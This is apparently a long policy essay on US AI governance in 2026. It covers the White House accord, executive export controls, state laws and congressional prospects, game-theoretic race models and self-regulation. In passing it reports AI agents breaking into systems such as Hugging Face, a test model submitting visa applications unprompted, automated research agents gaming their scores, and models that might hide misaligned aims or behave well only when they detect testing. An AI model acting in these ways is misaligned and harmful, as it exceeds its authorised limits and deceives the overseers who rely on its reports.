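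The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Some commentators call it by its title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). The internal controls are meant to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems they were not meant to enter. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set the standards themselves. The text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to put these measures into law, and Trump called the accord morally binding, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. The companies have since said they want the board committees to first meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

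A company that broke its promises might still face legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. But the accord has no measurable standard for a good control or a competent auditor, so it would be hard to prove that a company that did the minimum had deceived anyone.

In October the administration put less emphasis on voluntary cooperation. Trump had just created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. Its first action was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to gain more power over the companies. The directive followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State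 Department spokesman. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". However, Congress has not passed a law requiring such reports.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's main targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. It was also told to advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The task force may help against misuse, but it adds no safety duties for developers.

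Developers do have duties under older, general laws. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, argues that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies. Judges have let several lawsuits of this kind go ahead. Khan also wants prosecutors to hold executives accountable for break-ins by their companies' systems. That may be difficult, because the main federal computer crime law punishes people who break in intentionally, and it isn't obvious whose intention counts when agents attack a company without being told to. Lawsuits also come after the harm. The threat of damages may make a developer more careful about ordinary accidents, but it is a weak deterrent if the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company or kill the people who would sue.

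### Too early or too late

Regulators can change a new technology fairly easily early on, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it has become expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980.

Americans have mostly regulated late, and the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) gives examples. Doctors identified black lung disease among coal miners in the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969. Congress created a stock market regulator in 1934, five years after the crash.

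The European Union ran into trouble because it regulated AI early. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which now cause the most concern. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on these models. The rules for high-risk systems were then delayed, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

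The United States has already seen the difficulty of acting late. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", according to *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). The more people build their work around a model, the more disruptive it is to withdraw, and the more voters and businesses will object.

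Laws that mainly produce information suffer least from this problem. A legislature can require incident reports before it knows which danger is most serious, and little is lost if the reports reveal little. The reports also give later lawmakers some of the knowledge that early ones lack. But this approach assumes that there will be time to act on what people learn. If recursive self-improvement made models much more capable within a few months, a report on last quarter's incidents might reach officials too late to be useful.

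Shocks can also produce laws very quickly. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, thinks another incident as shocking as the Hugging Face attack could make the willingness to act 10 or 100 times greater. He wants people to draft good bills now, because the public may be so angry by then that politicians interfere with AI companies for the sake of it. An underreaction could then become an overreaction within weeks. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June may have been a small example, since officials caused a worldwide outage within days of a reported jailbreak.

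### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies no longer oppose regulation in general, but they often oppose particular bills. The Los Angeles Times says they favour regulation they have designed themselves. OpenAI published a blueprint for governing AI in June, but in October its chief executive, Sam Altman, advocated a "lighter touch" and said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits.

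Both state laws replaced stricter proposals. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the attorney general to sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Meta and Google had opposed the bill. Newsom signed the milder SB 53 a year later. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the fines.

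Lobbying did not necessarily decide either case. Newsom reasonably objected that SB 1047 singled out models for their size instead of the danger of their use. But all the changes went in the direction the industry wanted.

Money may matter more in Congress. Khan argues that unlimited campaign spending has distorted Congress so much that popular bipartisan bills fail or never get a vote. A super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, can target one legislator as a warning to others. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic has spent on the other side, giving $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

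Spending doesn't guarantee a result. Elon Musk gave $158 million to a super PAC that supported the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*, and the Democrat won. But that race was mostly about prices and Trump, and voters had strong opinions about both. Donors probably have more influence on issues over which few voters would punish a politician, and AI is still one of them.

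### The argument from China

Many American politicians fear that any rule that slows American developers will help Chinese ones. This is a strong argument against long pauses that only one country observes, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to report incidents, which hardly slows them down. Requiring them to protect model weights would even help the United States stay ahead, because Chinese spies could otherwise steal the weights. One security expert quoted in CPO Magazine thinks that ignoring the problems regulation is meant to solve could become a competitive disadvantage.

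The administration has also applied the argument unevenly. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the June order against Anthropic "baffling", according to Hendrix. Officials had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China, yet they cut off close allies who were using Mythos to find security holes in critical systems. Fear of China can explain why Congress rejects a pause, but it poorly explains why there is no federal law on security or incident reports. Wiblin thinks majorities in both parties already support protecting model weights and tightening chip export controls.

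### The veto and the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and the new Congress will meet in January 2027. The Associated Press's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that Trump vowed to veto Democratic legislation.

The day after the election, Democrats and their allies had 54 Senate seats and Republicans had 44, with Alaska and Mississippi uncalled (The Indian Express, *US midterm election results 2026*, 2026). A few days later, Democrats had at least 252 of the 435 House seats, with 25 races uncalled (Novak, *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*). Wiblin gives the Democrats 56 Senate seats, which would require them to win both Alaska and Mississippi. On 4 November, the Republican was ahead in Alaska, and Mississippi was nearly tied.

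Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority keeps debate going indefinitely. With 54 to 56 seats, Democrats would need four to six Republican votes. Wiblin thinks that is achievable for an AI bill, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have also pushed for action.

Overriding a veto is much harder because it takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need at least 11 Republican votes in the Senate, and in the House they would be 13 votes short even if they won every uncalled race. Trump's opposition therefore matters more than the size of the Democratic victory, unless he changes his mind or many Republicans oppose him.

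Congress could still act on AI without passing a separate AI law. It could add a measure to a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin would most like to use such a bill to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models by agreement with their developers. Senators could also question and reject nominees for jobs that involve AI.

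Hearings are probably the most useful step in the short run, because they don't need Trump's signature. Committees could make company staff testify under oath about which models they are training, how much computing power they use, and whether they have left embarrassing safety results unpublished. The testimony wouldn't force any developer to change its behaviour, but it would give Congress knowledge it lacks and make mistakes in a later law less likely.

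Lorica considers security requirements for training the least controversial proposal before the new Congress. He doubts most of the others will pass soon, but expects some to become loyalty tests in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary. That is quite possible, since a Democrat who wants to run against Trump's record can still use a bill that Trump vetoes.

### The charge that governments do too little

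In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler objects that the accord lets companies decide how much oversight they will have and what it will cover. The terms support his objection, because the signatories choose their own auditors and set the standards at their own meetings. In Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* (2024), he and Blair Levin called for enforceable safety standards for every company, arguing that companies would otherwise cut corners and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences.

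Others would build on Trump's own measures. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes the June order and asks Congress to make its reviews mandatory (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026).

Wiblin's more serious criticism is that without a slowdown while models are around human level, it is more likely than not that developers will build a misaligned superintelligence able to hide its aims, and that this or some other mistake will lead to disaster. None of the measures in the table would force a slowdown. Wiblin wants California to act as a stopgap because he doubts Congress can do enough in time.

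Unlike Wiblin's demand for a slowdown, Wheeler's complaint doesn't depend on a very high estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent may reasonably oppose a pause, but would still have trouble justifying the lack of a federal law that requires developers to secure their weights or report a break-in. Such duties cost little compared with what the companies spend on training. They would also help against ordinary cybercrime, so they could be worth having even if the larger fears turned out to be wrong.

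### The charge that they do too much

The administration objects to guardrails mainly because it believes they would reduce innovation and freedom. When Trump signed the June order, the White House posted that it was not overseeing models, since "that level of government overreach" would have a chilling effect on speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. This could be a good objection to licensing every model, but it is a weak one to the state laws, which mostly require companies to publish and report information. Developers kept releasing frontier models in 2026 while SB 53 was in force.

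Yet Trump's own Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June through a private "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence, without a published rule that applies to everyone. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explains in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the restriction covers foreigners inside the United States because giving them access counts as a "deemed export", as if the product had been sent abroad. The Biden administration had generally left new technologies out of that rule because of the effect on business. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026).

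Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who sits on the Super Intelligence Force, has since vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Cato Institute objects that no law written for AI limits this power. Officials can block a model without meeting a set threshold or publishing their reasons, and the company can't appeal. Cato fears that a president could use safety as an excuse to punish a company whose chatbot says things he dislikes. This fear is plausible, since the Federal Trade Commission intends to treat some ideological bias in AI as a deceptive practice.

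Companies have some recourse to the courts, so Cato slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that they have none. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June order, and Anthropic went to court when the government labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how the government used its models. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the review that courts normally apply to federal agencies. A company would have to rely on narrower grounds, such as the right to free speech, and could lose months of sales before a judge decided.

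### Few duties and wide discretion

Wheeler and Cato are describing the same American government, which requires too little of AI companies in general but gives officials too much power over any single company. Under the accord, a developer could do almost nothing and face no certain penalty, while another that followed it fully could still lose its best product within hours.

The lack of duties also encourages officials to act at their own discretion. If a model alarms them, they have no AI law to apply, so they use powers meant for other purposes, such as export controls. Companies that fear those powers then agree to nominally voluntary terms. The accord may therefore have more force than its text suggests, but that force depends on who is in office and which companies that person is angry with.

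The one real advantage of discretion is speed. If thieves had just stolen the weights of a dangerous model, nobody would want to wait for Congress. This justifies an emergency power that expires quickly, but not an open-ended one. Unpredictable power is also a poor way to make companies careful, because a developer that can't tell what will get its model banned has more reason to court officials than to improve its tests. According to Hendrix, the June order followed concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models.

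Americans for Responsible Innovation wants stricter AI rules and Adam Thierer wants fewer, but both criticized the August framework for being secret, Nolan reports. A statute could address part of each complaint. It could set duties for every large developer, specify when the government may block a model, and require the government to publish its reasons and let the company appeal. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, think only legislation can restore public trust after leaders have swung between industry self-regulation and strict approvals before release.

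Europe comes closer to this arrangement, because the AI Act sets out both developers' duties and the Commission's powers. Companies there complain more about the cost and complexity of the rules than about sudden orders. A similar US law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress. It would take away powers that his officials now use freely, which gives him a second reason to veto it.

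## How competition affects the care developers take

Without a law that binds every developer, a company that spends an extra month on safety tests risks falling behind one that doesn't. How much danger this adds depends on how close the race is and what the companies know about one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, and later researchers have extended and disputed that model.

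### A race between teams

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ. Each also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

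A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, skipping every precaution adds only 1 to a score that depends mostly on capability. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat even the strongest team by skipping precautions, if the strongest team takes them.

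Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. For example, there might be two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose the same safety level, s, which is the probability that the winner avoids disaster. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Because a win is worth s, the team gains s points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases disaster is now one point more likely, so it also loses half a point. The gain and loss are equal when s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

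If each of two teams knows only its own capability, a random number between 0 and 1, it sets its safety at half that number. The stronger a team is, the more care it can take without falling behind. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages two-thirds. Its safety therefore averages one-third, which makes the average risk 67 per cent.

When both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one would drop every precaution if that let it win, so the stronger one can be only as careful as its lead allows. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the stronger team's safety is 0.3. The average lead is one-third, so the risk is again 67 per cent.

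The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Teams know nothing (%) | Teams know their own capability (%) | Teams know everyone's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50 | 78 | 67 |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

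The most capable team wins in all of these cases, so cutting corners never changes who wins. In the first case, a rule that forced both teams to be completely safe would double each team's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5. But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.82 while its rival obeyed would get 0.54. Both teams therefore have reason to want the rule but also to break it, so a promise without inspections may not be enough to make them comply.

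### Why knowing more can be worse

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, ignorant teams take every precaution. If they learn their own capabilities, the risk rises to 33 per cent, because a team that learns it is weak expects to lose unless it cuts corners. A team that learns it is strong can't offset this by taking more care, because it was already taking every precaution.

When teams also learn about their rivals, the risk can rise or fall. When enmity is high, a close rival frightens the leader into taking risks. When enmity and µ are both low, as in the table's fourth row, public information is safer than private information. In that case, the weaker team would rather let its rival win than risk a disaster, and a leader who knows this can be more careful.

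This is a weak argument for keeping developers ignorant today. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were ignorant of their own capabilities because nobody knew how hard the task would be. Companies now run their models on the same published tests and can try one another's products. They also need some information to make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder trust.

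The result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) presents a later model in which public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead makes victory much more likely. With public information, racers who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut back on safety.

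Wrong information about a rival can be worse than accurate information or none. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a racer that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat started Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany was building a bomb, and later decided that he had overestimated the threat.

### What more teams do

More teams usually mean more danger. With e = 1, µ = 2 and public information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. When teams have no information, adding more of them lowers each team's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

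As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. Merging developers into one project would therefore usually, but not always, reduce the risk in this model.

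### One winner or several

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all earn money from AI at the same time, and a company that releases the second-best AI model this spring can release the best one in the autumn. Losing is therefore less bad for real companies than it is in the race model when enmity is near 1. The race model's assumption of a single winner fits better if recursive self-improvement would turn a small lead into a permanent one.

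People who disagree about racing often disagree about the size of this prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if the winner gains a large enough advantage, developers may deploy early however large the catastrophe is. A developer that expects its rival to deploy anyway will suffer the catastrophe whether or not it holds back, so the size of the catastrophe gives it little reason to wait.

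*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. It argues that people overestimate the gains from winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, even a purely selfish developer should slow down. The argument is more convincing when rivals are still deciding how hard to compete than when they are already going as fast as they can.

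Developers could also shrink the prize for winning by agreeing to share the winner's gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the race model to study such an agreement. It would lower enmity between developers, which reduces the danger in the model. It works less well when rivals worry more about each other's power than about each other's profits.

### Whether safety always costs speed

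Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a team down. Many do, but a more reliable model is easier to sell, and better security helps stop rivals from stealing it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks careful companies can also win staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they rejected about the responsible practice that made them choose Anthropic. He claims that other companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

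Amodei is describing his own company's success, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's rivals respond by racing harder as well as copying its safety practices, and that a company could set a good example from second place. The objection is strong, since Amodei accepts that the method still works to some extent for a company that is behind. A company can attract recruits with practices that outsiders notice and that require little sacrifice, but a long delay is less likely to attract them.

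### When rivals can watch each other stop

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and never respond to one another. In January 2026, by contrast, both Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, indicated they would favour slowing down if every competitor did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote them in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what it would take for developers to slow down together.

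In their model, two firms keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good, and both go on earning money afterwards. Each further advance at the frontier brings some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If another month's work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent, it is worth a 2 per cent risk of losing everything, but not a 4 per cent risk.

Once the risk outweighs the gain, each firm wants to stop if its rival will stop too. If each can see immediately when the other has stopped, both will stop by that point. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster is certain, because neither expects its own stop to make its rival stop in time.

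The outcome also depends on how strongly each firm fears that its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. If that fear is strong enough, both race to disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop immediately or never. Faster detection can make things worse up to a point, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. Very fast detection removes this problem.

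These results are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues because they concern a different kind of information. Knowing that a rival is nearly as capable can make a developer reckless, but seeing that the rival has stopped can make it safe for the developer to stop too. It may therefore be more useful for rivals to verify each other's pauses than to publish more test scores.

In the model, however, firms count only their own profits, so they may stop well after the point that would be best for everyone else, and even a monopolist would keep going for a time.

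Rivals that deal with each other repeatedly can also strike bargains. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. Both keep to the deal because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. When the rewards for being first are high, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

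### Leads, laggards and cheaper safety

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how a better safety method can make a race more dangerous. It models two states racing to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge grows by chance through three levels, and a state that reaches the third can deploy without risk. Before that, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. At level two, it can also choose to deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

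In one example, the leader is at level two, the laggard is at level one and enmity is 0.3. If each use of the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, the states can settle on waiting. They deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up, and otherwise wait until one of them reaches level three. If the risk falls below about 17 per cent, each immediately deploys its most powerful version. With the example's other settings, cutting the risk of each attempt from 22 to 16 per cent raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4 to about 17 per cent.

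Risk compensation is the habit of taking more risks when protection improves. It matters most when caution is holding a developer back. For example, Anthropic is keeping some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Better filters will therefore give more people access to more capable models. That could still be worthwhile, since customers would benefit and the filters might work very well.

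By contrast, if racers are already using their most powerful technology, making it safer lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this happens more often when enmity is high. Their result is therefore a reason to check whether a small safety improvement would persuade somebody to deploy a system that is still dangerous, not a reason to stop safety research.

A large lead can make a race to build AI safer or more dangerous. If the trailing developer has little chance of winning, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. But if it is hostile and its inferior technology has a fair chance of working, it may gamble on that technology immediately, and the leader may take more risks to finish first. In that case, the race becomes safer when the trailing developer catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

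American export controls on chips are meant to keep Chinese developers behind. In this model, the controls reduce the danger if they leave China with no realistic chance of catching up, but could increase it if they leave China capable and desperate to catch up. Stafford and colleagues advise against relying on such calculations and suggest reducing enmity first, since lower enmity never raises the risk in their model. However, the model is about states, and even the worst rivalry between American companies is much milder than a military one.

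### The unilateralist's curse

Developers could take too many risks even if none of them cared about winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member can take a certain step alone and judges independently whether it would do more good than harm, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for the whole group.

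Suppose five developers could each publish the weights of a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41 per cent. With ten developers, it would be 65 per cent. If commercial pressure raised each developer's chance of error to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one of the five publishes would be 67 per cent.

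These calculations assume that developers make mistakes independently. Real developers rely on similar tests and read the same research, so their mistakes will often coincide. The table compares three cases, in which all five developers share a single judgement never, half the time, or always. When they don't share one, they judge independently.

| The five judgements | At least one wrongly acts (%) | A majority would wrongly act (%) |
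|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41 | 0.9 |
| Shared half the time | 25 | 5 |
| Always shared | 10 | 10 |

When companies' errors are correlated, it is less likely that any company will act, but a majority vote is also less useful, because it nearly eliminates independent errors but doesn't reduce shared ones. If every company relies on the same faulty test, for example, adding more companies to the vote won't help.

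The curse also applies to pauses. If a joint pause needs all five developers and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause fails 41 per cent of the time. An agreement that any one member can veto can therefore easily fail, even if every member means well.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, allow for the chance that they are the over-optimistic one, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses allowing for one's own fallibility, since people who do so are less likely to act wrongly.

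*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record supports acting without permission. Bostrom and colleagues themselves mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed with the leak. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have deferred too much for other reasons. For AI, the case for deferring to others is strongest when a step can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights.

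### How close the race is now

The leading developers appear to be close together. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He has a commercial interest in how people see the race, and the size of the gap in months depends on which tests one uses. thezvi thinks the lead over China is larger in practice, because matching existing models is easier than advancing the frontier.

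If Amodei is roughly right, the race resembles the public-information case with a small lead. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead by delaying for six weeks if its rivals kept going. Amodei announced a delay of that length on 30 November, moving the start of Anthropic's next big training run from November to January. The company's smaller-scale research continues.

No other company seems to have matched Anthropic's delay so far. On 1 December, Gangwar was still asking whether any would slow down, in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). OpenAI's leaders responded within hours of Amodei's essay but proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That article, dated 3 December, mentions no matching delay.

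A few days is too short to conclude that rivals will never follow. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI had also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns, so companies do sometimes hold back without waiting for others. OpenAI did match Anthropic's earlier promise to let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. That fits the idea that competitors copy safety practices more readily when doing so doesn't delay them much.

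Rivals would also find it hard to match a delay they can't see. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original November date and the new one. The delay is probably real, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. But a competitor can't watch the training run start, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model such slow detection can keep both sides racing. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January. A longer delay would test the race models better, because Anthropic could lose most of whatever lead it has.

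## Leaving alignment to the companies that build the models

Anthropic's six-week delay is an example of self-regulation, because the company chose to delay, set the length and can end the delay whenever it likes. People who favour self-regulation, such as Zuckerberg, think a developer's own experts should decide how to make a model safe and when to hold it back. Amodei has supplied many of the arguments for self-regulation, although he doesn't think it is enough.

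### The argument from expertise

The argument has four steps:

1. Whether a model does what people intend depends on how its developer trains and tests it, so alignment is a technical problem.
2. Most of the researchers best able to solve it work for the developers, which also hold the models they need to study.
3. Outsiders usually see a model only when it is finished, so they learn about its faults late.
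4. A careful company at the frontier can show that good safety practices are affordable, and its rivals will copy them.

In support of the first step, Amodei argues that the odds of an AI disaster aren't fixed, because they depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. But a developer also has to decide how much danger is acceptable, which isn't a technical question. An engineer can estimate how likely a dam is to burst, but her training gives her no special right to decide how much risk the town below should bear. Anthropic already makes such decisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires it to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks they create.

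The second step is more convincing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to seriously deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Today's models have many of the faults that researchers want to understand. If he is right, the best alignment research needs the newest models, and only their developers have access to those before release.

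Developers can see their models' faults before anyone else, but they don't always look. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that month's attack on its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The last step is Amodei's "race to the top". Besides attracting recruits, a careful company can publish safety techniques for others to adopt and risk analyses that help the public judge the industry. Amodei stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The best evidence for his idea comes from legislation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the safety frameworks that companies wrote for themselves served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. That is an achievement, but legislators had to turn the example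 into a duty for less careful companies.

### Alignment research by AI

If AI systems can do alignment research, the developers' advantage may grow, because they get the best systems first. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI systems can do this research, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic.

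They chose ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours to correct it in a small open-weight model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and then tried again. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions.

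Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, averaged over three to five tests. They used a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together, so a single test without improvement gave a method a score of zero. They also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

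The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, their best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not been working towards. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults, and Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

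Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had an advantage. The humans could not see a score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. On three of the seven faults, the agents had little to beat, because no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

The comparison is more informative about cost. At about $4 an hour each, five agents could work the full 48 hours for $960, not counting the chips, while one researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200.

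Another experiment was closer to a developer's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, while the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 per cent. Only Anthropic could provide that early version, which supports the argument from expertise. But a well-funded university could repeat the main experiments, because their code is public and they used open-weight models, mostly public tests and an AI model that Anthropic sells.

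The method works only for faults that somebody can measure. Even then, 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent) involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about research that nobody can easily grade. Such work could look convincing and still contain errors that both humans and agents miss. A company would then believe it had aligned its next model when it hadn't. The study by Chen and colleagues is therefore good evidence that companies can cheaply reduce known faults, but it is much less reassuring about a model that behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested.

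### How a safety framework works

Companies turn their experts' judgement into rules through safety frameworks. Karnofsky (2024) calls these rules "if-then commitments" in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. A framework sets a capability threshold, and tests show whether a model has crossed it. If it has, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before proceeding.

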